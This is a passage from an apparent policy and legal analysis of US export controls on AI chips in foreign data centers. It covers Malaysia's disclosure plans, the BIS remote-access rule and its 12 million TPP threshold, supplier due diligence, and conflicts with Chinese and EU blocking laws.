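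In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law on disclosing GPU imports and power use that is meant to fill some of this gap. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reported him saying that American officials who needed confirmation could "always check with the government". The disclosure requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

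For now, Malaysia could confirm little. Johari's ministry was still collecting details of the operators' Chinese customers. The analyst Royce Tan pointed out that Malaysia had never required operators to disclose this information and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them. Some operators provide only space and power for other companies' servers and may not know who uses them. The government does not expect to bring the bill to parliament until 2027. Operators serving large Chinese customers need their American licenses by February 17 of that year, so BIS will probably have to judge the first applications without the new data.

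The law's technical requirements are also unsettled. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to work out how many AI chips a building contains from its power consumption alone. It noted that Johari had not said whether operators would report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. An assurance based on this law would be much stronger if operators reported serial numbers, because BIS could compare them with exporters' lists.

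### When the chips have arrived

The home state has the most leverage before the chips are delivered. Afterwards, it can refuse to supply more but cannot take back the ones it has already approved.

In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian businesses to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. BIS will now presume that it should deny applications to supply them, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The listing does not directly affect servers that are already running, or any that have reached China.

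The threat to future chip supply can still be powerful if a host is in the middle of building data centers. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Only 55 of its 117 approved projects have begun operating. Not all of the other 62 will need AI chips, but the government has a lot to lose.

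Buyers seem to feel the pressure quickly. Within weeks of the November rule, The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* described stalled shipments to Singapore and reports that Nvidia and other suppliers had paused or reduced deliveries. Singapore's government said those reports were unconfirmed. Hendrichs expected new projects to slip by months, partly because lenders wait when a borrower doesn't know when its chips will arrive. These delays also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong, which is a reason not to use the threat often.

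Staged delivery is one way to keep some leverage. Suppose BIS releases the example cluster's 10,000 chips in five batches of 2,000 and reviews the host's conduct before each one. It can still withhold 8,000 chips after the first batch, but only 2,000 after the fourth and none after the fifth. A host that knows which delivery is the last has less and less reason to comply as that delivery approaches, unless it also expects to need spare parts and newer chips.

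The first batch alone may be enough for a serious violation:

2,000 × 15,800 = 31.6 million TPP

This is about 2.6 times the 12 million TPP threshold for the remote-access control. To keep each batch below that threshold, BIS would have to send no more than 759 chips at a time, in 14 deliveries, and the second batch would still take the total over the threshold.

Staging also depends on quick detection. If a batch arrives every three months and BIS needs ten months to prove a violation that began just after the first, three more batches will have arrived, leaving only one to withhold. Some BIS verifications have stayed open for more than a year, so a ten-month delay is plausible. Longer intervals would help, but they would leave the operator paying for a half-empty building.

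An expiring approval such as G42's requires the recipient to make the case for renewal. G42's approval ends on April 6, 2027, without BIS having to prove a breach. But its expiry would affect only new shipments. The July rule does not limit how many chips G42 can receive before then, so a company that doubted its approval would be renewed would have reason to order as many as it could. Losing the approval might also matter less than it appears, since G42 could apply for ordinary licenses with a presumption of approval.

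American-operated sites give the United States leverage even after the chips are delivered. If Microsoft runs the data center, US authorities can order the parent company to cut off a customer, and can fine it or prosecute its managers if it refuses. BIS seems to put considerable weight on this. It exempts American-owned recipients in all five Southeast Asian and Latin American countries, and it lets G42 and Core42 keep their approval if they become American companies. However, many governments want AI chips under domestic control. According to Hendrichs, those affected by the November rule would include national AI projects and research institutes that want to own their chips.

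An American operator would best protect the example cluster against a private customer or manager who cheats, but would do much less against the host government, which could seize the building. Staged delivery would limit how many chips the government could seize, and the two measures could be combined. An expiring approval adds the most protection when the host expects to keep buying chips for years.

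### Whether the promise is worth having

The argument for assurances is that a cooperative host has police and legal powers on its own territory. Pressure over future access can also lead a government to acquire new powers. Malaysia adopted its permit rule while the United States was pressing it to keep advanced chips from reaching China, and its planned disclosure law would provide information that no Malaysian agency had before.

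A critic could object that the arrangement depends on a government with a conflict of interest. Data centers bring the host investment, and each violation it reports could reduce its future supply, so its officials may prefer not to look closely. On November 12, 2026, Johari said Malaysia had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. By November 24, after BIS had filed its Entity List action against Speedmatrix, he said agencies were carrying out verification. The listing may have prompted the change, but a police inquiry was also under discussion and could explain it.

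The conflict is sharper in the UAE because the government giving the assurance may also use the chips. The Emirati Ministry of Defense can receive them without a license. If the ministry misused them, other agencies of the same government would have to expose the misuse, which any government would likely be reluctant to do.

The home state may also hesitate to carry out its threat. BIS justified the UAE's new status by citing its military partnership with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. These ties may encourage the UAE to keep its word, but they also give Washington more to lose by punishing a breach. American chip companies would lose sales too. A host could therefore reasonably expect a minor violation to bring only a warning and perhaps a delayed shipment.

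These objections are strongest against assurances that only the two governments can check. BIS could answer some of them by publishing the security standards and the penalties for a breach, while keeping site layouts and customer names confidential. It will have an early opportunity to do this when it decides, by April 2027, whether to renew its approval of G42 and Core42. If BIS renews the approval and explains what the companies did to earn it, other hosts will learn what they need to offer. Without that explanation, they would learn little except that good relations with Washington help.

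## Reaching foreign data centers through chip suppliers and cloud operators

BIS can regulate the companies that sell chips to a foreign data center without a promise from the host government. It can make the sale unlawful if the buyer will rent too much computing power to the wrong customers. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, part of the November 2026 rule on remote access, applies this restriction to AI chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, which can raise the same concerns as shipping the servers to China.

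### Who needs a license

The license requirement applies first to whoever ships the hardware, such as a chip designer, a server maker or a reseller. It also applies to an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer after delivery, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.

The control applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It covers only data centers outside the United States, because chips installed domestically have not been exported. A Chinese developer could rent 5,000 chips in Texas without triggering section 744.24, although American authorities could at least demand the operator's records.

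WilmerHale found no exception in section 744.24 for American-owned data centers abroad. An American cloud provider in Malaysia could therefore import its chips without a license but still need one to serve a large Chinese customer.

BIS reviews license applications case by case. It can also tell a company by letter that particular shipments need a license, which ends any argument about what the company knew. Such a letter would let BIS act on intelligence about one data center before it had enough evidence for a public case.

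### Counting to 12 million

The limit of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100 chips, is roughly a thirteenth of what the example cluster holds. It translates into fewer chips with each new generation, as figures from National Law Review show for Nvidia's products:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
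| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. But that allowance covered chips delivered, while section 744.24 counts computing power made available to restricted companies. The example cluster's operator can own all 10,000 chips and stay within the limit if it rents only 500 of them to Chinese companies. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the computing power made available to all such customers, so renting 400 chips to each of two Chinese companies would put the operator over the limit.

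BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several such sites. A digital link between the sites is enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

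The limit seems easier to avoid by using unrelated operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five companies in different countries, for a total of 3,500 chips, without any one operator exceeding 12 million TPP. If the developer then connected the five sites to train one model, the sites might count as linked, but a supplier to one of them would have little chance of finding out. Training across five sites would be slower and more awkward than using a single cluster. This drawback would matter less for running finished models, because each site can answer requests independently.

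TPP also measures how fast chips can work rather than how much work they do over time, so a customer below the limit can keep its chips running all year.

### What the supplier has to find out

Suppliers need a license only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under US export rules, this includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. A supplier that strongly suspects the truth cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS also expects suppliers to collect evidence that they lack such knowledge. In practice, a sale should go roughly as follows:

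1. The supplier asks the operator how it screens its customers and gets enough detail to show BIS.
2. The operator checks whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.
3. Both companies consider what the customers do with the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, a customer from an unrestricted country still counts if the supplier has reason to know that it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
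4. If the total exceeds 12 million TPP, the supplier applies for a license. If not, it can ship without one under this control, but it must warn the recipient that a later switch to restricted use needs BIS's permission.

The ownership check is meant to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through a spinoff or restructuring. But the check covers control as well as ownership, while the license requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. If a founder in Shanghai controls a company with headquarters in Singapore and no parent, a careful operator could be unsure whether the rule applies to it. According to Holland & Knight, BIS appears to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control.

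Tracing the models is harder still. Suppose a server maker in California sells to an operator in Johor, which rents to a startup in Singapore, which provides a model to a retailer in Hangzhou. For the server maker to learn about the retailer, the startup has to tell the operator, and the operator has to tell the server maker. Either could withhold this information without lying, because neither normally needs to know its customers' customers.

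Even a diligent cloud operator checks its customers mostly through documents. A search of company registers should identify a subsidiary of a well-known Chinese group, but it could miss a front company whose registered owner is a stand-in. Usage logs might show more, such as logins from China, but a customer can hide these by routing its connection through another country.

For sales of H200 and weaker chips to China itself, BIS's January 2026 policy in the Federal Register requires applicants to give BIS a list of remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Section 744.24 instead leaves most of the collection of such information to suppliers, who must be able to produce the records for BIS.

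### When the operator will not answer

The host state's consent matters here because, if the host forbids disclosure, the operator may not be able to lawfully tell its supplier anything.

BIS applies the presumption of knowledge to the supplier whenever an operator's response is "declining or being unable" to provide the information, without distinguishing between the two. The supplier might overcome the presumption by getting the information from the customers themselves, if local law lets them give it. Otherwise, it has to apply for a license or give up the sale.

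The penalty for silence is therefore lost supply. No American court has to order the operator to do anything, and the host government cannot prevent Nvidia or Supermicro from turning down an order. But the loss affects chips the operator does not have yet. Suppose 5 percent of the example cluster's chips fail each year and the operator cannot replace them. After five years it would still have about 7,700 chips:

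10,000 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7,740

This is ten times the limit. At that rate, failures alone would take about 50 years to reduce the cluster to 760 chips. The operator would suffer much sooner from lacking newer chips, since competitors could offer the same computing power with fewer machines and less electricity.

The operator may benefit more from lying to its supplier than from withholding information. If it sends a plausible but false customer list, the supplier may see no warning sign and ship the chips in good faith. BIS would then need a whistleblower, intelligence or an on-site check to discover the truth, and the host state can block the check.

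Suppliers also have mixed motives, because they earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. The presumption of knowledge counters this incentive by putting a supplier at legal risk when it accepts an incomplete answer. It works best on companies with assets and managers in the United States. A small reseller in a host state that refuses to cooperate can ignore the rule as long as it can find stock.

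The rule came out while US authorities were investigating Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The company says its business is lawful. The Vanguard USA wrote at the time that the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a special list. BIS added it to the Entity List later that month.

The diversion allegation does not depend on section 744.24, because sending those chips to China without a license was already illegal. The new control would apply if Megaspeed rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies from data centers elsewhere. The Entity listing makes this question less important for future supply, because it applies regardless of who Megaspeed's customers are. BIS only has to cite a risk of diversion, so it can use the Entity List even when it cannot obtain a company's records, though this gives the company fewer chances to show that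 it did nothing wrong.

### Recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers programs that rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video in a social media feed, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman.

BIS's reason for the exemption is that recommending products does not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption is difficult to police because the same H100 can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and an officer looking at the server would see no difference. Someone would have to examine the programs or find telltale patterns in how the chips are used, and only the operator or its customer can easily provide that evidence.

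The condition that the system be used "exclusively" for recommendations also creates problems for honest companies. A shopping site might use 2,000 chips to recommend products and 100 more to write product descriptions. Read literally, the condition could disqualify the whole system from the exemption, even though the 100 chips alone would be far below the limit.

### Services that were already running

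Operators that were already serving restricted companies must have a license by February 17, 2027, so an operator that applies early could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. The deadline applies to services that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. A&O Shearman notes that BIS does not define the term here, though it may be reasonable to assume it includes anything over 12 million TPP.

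The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. An operator that continues to serve the same customer on the same chips has not received a new shipment or changed the use of an old one. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions" rather than a fine, possibly because the legal basis is unclear.

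Applying may also be risky. BIS claims that some of these services have been illegal since October 2023, under an older control on chips supplied "for an entity" based in a restricted country. It says this phrase has always covered a remote customer that uses more than half of a data center's computing power. An operator with such a customer would have to describe the arrangement in its application, giving BIS evidence of what it regards as a violation.

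The older control can apply even below the new limit. In a data center with 600 H100s, a Chinese customer renting 350 would be far below 12 million TPP but would use more than half of the chips. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves. If the host state shields an operator's records, the operator may prefer to stay silent.

### Whether BIS has the power

BIS advised in a January 2009 opinion that the export rules do not cover renting out computing power, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley Rein thinks the new rule narrows this position but does not completely overturn it.

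The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument by giving BIS explicit power to restrict cloud access to AI chips. The bill has some bipartisan support but had not become law by November 18, 2026, according to WilmerHale. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

BIS argues that it can act without the new law because it is still regulating chips. It describes the control as a "logical extension" of existing ones and requires the license for an export, a reexport or a transfer. This argument is convincing for new shipments, since a seller can be expected to ask how a buyer will use the chips. It is weaker when an operator uses chips it already owns to serve a new customer, although the export rules define a change of use as a transfer. It is weakest for services that were already running,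 because BIS cannot point to a shipment or a change of use.

The claim about 2023 is the most doubtful part. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review is openly sarcastic about a ban that companies are only now learning applied to them. The October 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote services, and BIS had not withdrawn its earlier opinions. The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, but a company that relied on those opinions has a strong argument that it had no fair warning.

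In a host state that refuses to cooperate, this dispute would matter mainly through its effect on suppliers. Even if a court ruled that BIS cannot regulate rentals themselves, BIS could probably still deny licenses for hardware shipments or put an operator on the Entity List. The duties on operators that already have their chips would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Objections from industry

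Suppliers and operators complain most readily about the work involved. Holland & Knight describes a "significant new compliance burden" on companies throughout the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers. Operators may also hesitate to show their customer lists to a supplier that sells to their competitors. The compliance work is easier to justify for a large order. A buyer of 1,250 servers has probably discussed its business in detail with the seller, and a few more questions would cost little compared with the servers. Asking the same questions could cost a reseller with many small customers more than the sale is worth.

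An independent auditor could ease concerns about commercial confidentiality by examining the customer list and certifying to the supplier only the total TPP that restricted companies use. BIS would have to say whether such a certificate is sufficient. The arrangement would not work where the host government forbids disclosure, because the auditor would still need to see the records.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", and five racks of B200 chips are enough to exceed it. BIS says the control targets computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models, with possible military and intelligence uses. Raising the threshold would spare more ordinary business customers from review, but would also let a restricted developer rent more chips in total from unrelated operators. BIS could instead keep the threshold and add up each customer's rentals across all operators, but it would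 need a central record of who rents what, and many host states do not collect that information.

The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can still amend it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to raise. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced any amendments or any licenses under section 744.24. If it waits for the comment period to end before changing the terms for existing services, operators will have at most 29 days' notice before their own deadline.

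## Cloud providers under two conflicting laws

Suppose an American company's local subsidiary runs the example cluster and rents 2,000 of the chips to a customer that BIS suspects is a front for a Chinese developer. BIS orders the parent company to identify the customer and cut it off. The host state forbids the subsidiary to do either. The group has staff and property in both countries, so either government can punish it for obeying the other.

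Two kinds of host-state law create this conflict. A disclosure ban forbids a company from giving information to a foreign government, and a blocking statute forbids it from obeying certain foreign laws. China has several of each. Its laws can affect a provider even when the host is Malaysia or Singapore, because a Chinese customer may be able to sue the provider in China, where it may have an office or a bank account.

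### What the laws forbid

| Instrument | What it forbids | Does a government have to act first? | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 (2021) | Giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | No | Fines, loss of business licenses |
| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, Article 12 (2021) | Carrying out "discriminatory" foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies | No | Lawsuits for damages |
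| Chinese Commerce Ministry's blocking rules (2021) | Obeying a particular foreign measure | Yes, by issuing a prohibition order | Warnings, fines, lawsuits |
| China's State Council Decree 835 (2026) | Carrying out a foreign measure, or helping to | Yes, by designating the measure as improper | Trade and travel restrictions, fines, lawsuits |
| EU Blocking Statute (1996) | Complying with certain foreign laws | Yes, by listing the law in an annex | A court can reinstate a canceled contract |

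Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is the main obstacle to identifying a customer. The law defines data as any record of information, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), so it covers paper contracts as well as usage logs. A serious breach can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan for the company and 500,000 yuan for each manager responsible, and the company can lose its business license. The fine is small for a company with 10,000 AI chips, but losing the license could close the data center.

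The article has two gaps. It covers only data stored in mainland China, so it does not apply to a customer file kept in Singapore, although other Chinese rules restrict sending some data abroad. It also covers only disclosure to foreign courts and law enforcement, whereas under BIS's remote-access rule, the operator answers questions from its chip supplier, a private company. A Chinese regulator could argue, however, that the supplier is collecting the answers on BIS's behalf.

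Decree 834, also from April 2026, makes such questions riskier by putting audits, questionnaires and supplier checks inside China under closer scrutiny. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* interprets this provision as referring to existing data and security laws rather than creating a new ban.

Article 36 could let China delay American chip sales that Washington is willing to license. Under BIS's January 2026 policy, an exporter applying to sell H200 chips to China must identify certain remote users. If the Chinese buyer keeps its customer records in mainland China, it may need Beijing's approval before it can supply those users' names for BIS.

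China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is more of an obstacle to cutting off a customer. It applies to both foreign and domestic companies (JD Supra), but Chinese law does not define which foreign measures are "discriminatory" (Mondaq). A provider may therefore not learn that a US chip rule counts as discriminatory until a customer sues.

The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules are more predictable because the ministry has to name each foreign measure it blocks. It issued its first order on May 2, 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries regardless of their global policies, though the ministry can grant exemptions.

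Decree 835 goes further. Once China's Justice Ministry has designated a foreign measure as improper, "no organization or individual" may carry it out or help to do so, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. Debevoise thinks this arguably applies to people outside China. Reed Smith says the possible penalties include asset freezes, trade bans and restrictions on leaving the country. A local manager could be barred from leaving despite having had no part in the decision at headquarters.

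On November 17, 2026, China threatened countermeasures against BIS's remote-access rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. As of early December, China does not appear to have designated the rule as improper or issued a prohibition order against it. It could do so quickly, since the Justice Ministry first used Decree 835 about a month after the decree came out. The Commerce Ministry, by contrast, took five years to issue its first order under the older rules.

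The EU Blocking Statute is much narrower, because Article 5 covers only the foreign laws listed in the annex. The EU adopted the statute in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and would have to add American chip rules to the annex before a provider in Frankfurt could cite it against BIS.

### How courts weigh the conflict

American judges approach such conflicts through comity, the respect that courts give to another state's laws and interests without being obliged to follow them. The leading case, decided in 1987, arose after an aircraft made by the French company Aérospatiale crashed in Iowa. The plaintiffs demanded technical documents that were in France, but handing them over without authorization could be a crime under French law.

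The US Supreme Court ruled that American judges could order disclosure without first using the international treaty on gathering evidence, and that the French ban did not take away this power. Judges were supposed to weigh the interests of both states, but they have overwhelmingly favored the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026). A provider that cites comity is therefore more likely to narrow a request than to defeat it.

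European courts have been at least as strict. In April 2024, EU officials investigating subsidies raided the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded emails stored on servers in China. The EU courts took the view that the company had to produce the emails if computers in its European offices could access them. On May 15, 2026, China's Justice Ministry responded by using Decree 835 to forbid anyone from assisting the EU's cross-border investigation.

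Geopolitechs doubts that the ban will make the EU back down, because the European Commission can proceed without the documents. In earlier trade cases, Chinese banks cited secrecy rules and withheld their loan files. The Commission then assumed the loans were subsidized, and in a case about coated paper it used interest rates from Taiwan to estimate how cheap they were. EU courts upheld the method.

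BIS's presumption of knowledge works similarly when an operator will not name its customers. BIS can use it to block the next shipment but still does not learn who is using the 2,000 chips, so the presumption would be of little help in a prosecution.

A company may also plead foreign compulsion, the defense that another state forced it to break the rule. Casares-Lauritsen writes in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that neither BIS nor the US Treasury's sanctions office recognizes this defense in its penalty guidelines. A provider that withheld a customer's name because the host state threatened to jail its staff could not count on a lower fine from BIS.

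Chinese courts have likewise rejected compliance with US law as an excuse. In October 2022, the Singaporean shipping company Ocean Network Express agreed to carry Hikvision cameras to Panama for Hikvision's Hong Kong subsidiary. Hikvision is a Chinese company on the US Entity List. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who the end users were. The subsidiary named only two destination countries, Venezuela and Nicaragua, and in June 2023 the carrier sent the cargo back to Shanghai.

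The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the carrier to pay the full value of the shipment, about 5 million yuan, plus interest. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the court applied the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law even though neither party to the contract was from mainland China and the contract specified Singapore law. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026 as a reference for other courts.

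Casares-Lauritsen sees a weakness in the carrier's position that a cloud provider could avoid. The carrier seems to have returned the cargo because of its own compliance policy, and no specific American prohibition required it to. He calls the difference between what foreign law requires and what a company does the "compulsion gap", and thinks lawsuits in China are easiest to win where the gap is wide.

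If the US order rests only on the 12 million TPP limit and the example cluster has no other restricted customers, the provider could comply by cutting the customer from 2,000 chips to 750. Closing the whole account, or turning away every Chinese customer, would go beyond what the rule requires.

Narrow compliance may still fail in a Chinese court. A pending case should show how much it helps. In early 2026, the Chinese company Haiyue sued two American banks for blocking about $40 million in transfers that US sanctions rules required the banks to block.

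In another pending case, Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, sued Dutch executives in China in May 2026 for about 8 billion yuan over measures taken by the Dutch government and a Dutch court. Neither case concerns rented computing power, and no court appears to have ruled on a conflict over AI chips.

The EU's main ruling on its Blocking Statute involves a communications provider, Telekom Deutschland, which ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions. In 2018, a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing service until the normal notice periods ran out. Telekom then gave ordinary notice, which the same court accepted, and the bank appealed.

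The appeal court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on December 21, 2021. Polieri and Nazar explain that a national court can reinstate a contract if the termination breached the statute, but must weigh the statute's aims against what the company would lose if the United States punished it. According to Linklaters, the EU court thought it relevant that Telekom had never applied for an exemption. A provider that wants to argue hardship should therefore ask the host for permission first, even if it expects a refusal.

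### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A host state can make a provider reconsider without a blocking statute. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs a large refinery in India, primarily because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13 percent of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other services. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

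Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. It argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In the meantime, it turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for email.

The court issued notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored everything on July 30, before the hearing. Rediff (2025) reported that the court recorded the immediate complaint as resolved and allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Nayara described this as a decision in its favor, but the court never had to decide whether Microsoft could follow EU sanctions in India.

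Nayara brought its breach-of-contract claim under India's arbitration law. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced Microsoft's decision to restore services, though the company may also have concluded that EU law allowed it to continue serving Nayara. Microsoft said it was in discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

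The case is an imperfect guide to what would happen if BIS gave the order. Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe, but its headquarters and top managers are in the United States, where BIS could put far more pressure on it than the EU can. The customer would also depend more on its provider. Nayara found another email provider within days, but a developer that lost 2,000 AI chips while training a model might wait months for replacements.

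### Subsidiaries and local operators

If the local provider is a subsidiary, the home state can act through the parent company. The parent appoints the subsidiary's managers and may control the software that assigns chips to customers, so it could close an account from its headquarters before a court in the host state could intervene. The parent may find it harder to identify the customer if the contract and payment records exist only in the local office, where staff must obey the local police.

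The host also has strong power over the subsidiary. It can order the staff to reconnect the customer, seize the building or cancel the operating license. BIS's preference for American-owned operators makes sense where the host is friendly or merely passive. In a hostile host state, American ownership means BIS has a company it can give orders to, but the host can use American property and staff as leverage.

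A local operator with no American parent, assets or bank accounts faces much less of a dilemma. It can obey the host's law and accept the loss of future chips. A blocking statute hardly changes its behavior, but it gives the operator a respectable reason for refusing to answer.

A local operator that looks independent may still rely on an American company for the software that runs its cluster. If so, BIS may be able to put pressure on that company.

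### What a provider can do

The simplest way for the provider to avoid the conflict is to leave the country, but the result for BIS depends on what happens to the chips. If the provider sells the data center to a local company, the customer can keep its 2,000 chips and BIS loses its leverage over the operator. BIS could forbid the sale as an in-country transfer, but the host could still seize the site and give it to a local buyer. Taking the chips out of the country would end the violation, if the host's customs service let them through.

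A provider can also hand operations to a local partner. In this arrangement, called a locally operated sovereign cloud, a company from the host state runs and usually owns the data center, while the foreign provider supplies the software and technical support. Host governments like this arrangement because foreign orders do not directly apply to the operator. The provider can truthfully tell BIS that it has no customer list and cannot close an account.

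BIS could still order the provider to withdraw its software and support. This would affect every customer of the data center, including those that did nothing wrong, and the partner might keep the cluster running for months without updates. If the provider's engineers can still log in from abroad, the EU courts' reasoning in the Nuctech case suggests that a judge could treat the records as within the provider's reach.

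Terms agreed in advance help most with identifying the customer. Before supplying any chips, the provider can require every customer to disclose its owners and agree that the provider may pass this information to BIS. Ocean Network Express asked for end-user details only after the cargo had reached Panama, and Casares-Lauritsen recommends settling such questions when the cargo is booked. But a customer's consent cannot replace the government approval that Article 36 requires.

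Contracts are a less reliable basis for cutting customers off. The Shanghai carrier relied on a clause that let it return cargo "in the event of risks or adverse consequences", and the court still ordered it to pay. The court reasoned in part that the choice of Singapore law was standard wording nobody had negotiated, so a negotiated contract might do a little better. But the court also held that the parties could not contract out of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and better drafting would not get around this.

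Renting out compute by the month might be safer for a provider, because it could decline to renew instead of breaking a contract. The Hamburg court accepted ordinary notice from Telekom, but since the EU court's ruling a provider can no longer assume that proper notice is enough.

Technical design can prevent the provider from complying with one of the two states. If only the local office can read the customer records, the parent cannot hand them over. This protects the parent from having to break the host's law, but not its supply of chips, because BIS's presumption applies to operators that cannot answer as well as to those that decline.

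The opposite design favors the home state. The provider could collect each customer's identity documents through an office in the United States and keep them there from the start. If the host state later imposed a ban, it could not take back records that BIS had already seen. The provider could also run the account system from the United States, so that access ends automatically if a customer fails to renew its ownership documents.

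BIS could make both measures a condition of licensing the subsidiary's chips. A host government that understood the purpose would probably insist on local records and local control before it let the data center open, so BIS would learn early whether that government was likely to cooperate later.

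## When the violator is a state-owned or state-backed operator

Suppose the host government owns the operator of the example cluster, and the operator rents 2,000 chips to a Chinese developer without a license from BIS. The operator keeps the customer records, and a ministry decides whether foreign officials may see them. The treasury receives the profits, and other ministries may be using some of the remaining 8,000 chips. An American request for help therefore goes to officials who share the operator's interest in refusing it.

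A host government may have much less to lose by cooperating when the operator is private. Singapore's authorities joined the US Commerce Department's on-site check of Megaspeed in June 2025, when American agents interviewed one of the company's executives, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If Singapore's government had owned Megaspeed, it would have been helping to build a case against its own company.

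### Owned, controlled or favored

In a state-owned company, the government holds most of the shares, directly or through other companies. In a state-controlled company, it may hold fewer but can still choose or overrule the managers. A national champion is a company that the government favors with contracts, cheap loans or protection from competitors, and it may be entirely private.

American rules draw the line between company and state in different places:

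| Rule | What it tests | Result for a state-linked operator |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act | Whether the state directly owns a majority | Possible immunity from civil lawsuits |
| Economic Espionage Act | Ownership, control, sponsorship or domination by a government | Can include national champions |
| July 2026 rule for the UAE | Whether the recipient is a government agency | State-owned corporations need a license or their own approval |
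| November 2026 remote-access rule | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | State ownership makes no difference |
| Affiliates Rule, suspended until January 10, 2027 | Whether listed parties own 50 percent or more | State ownership matters only if the owner is a listed party |

The difference between the first two tests can decide a case. The espionage law covers any entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A data center company that the state owns through two holding companies could easily meet that test but fail the one for immunity.

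BIS does not explain in the Federal Register why it excludes state-owned corporations from the license-free access to AI chips that it gives UAE agencies. One possible reason is that a corporation is more likely than a ministry to rent chips to outsiders. A ministry that imported chips and passed them to an unapproved state-owned company would break the rule, but BIS would have to discover the transfer.

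### The four steps when the host owns the operator

Detection is harder because the usual sources of evidence all depend on the government. It can keep out inspectors, withhold records and discourage whistleblowers, who would be accusing the state as well as their employer. However, public bodies sometimes publish purchasing records that a smuggler would hide.

Investigators first have to connect the violation to the operator, and then decide whether the government is responsible too. Broadly speaking, international law treats a state-owned company's conduct as an act of the state only if the company was exercising government powers, or acting on the government's instructions or under its control. Ownership records alone cannot prove that the government gave such instructions, for example that a minister told the operator to accept a Chinese customer.

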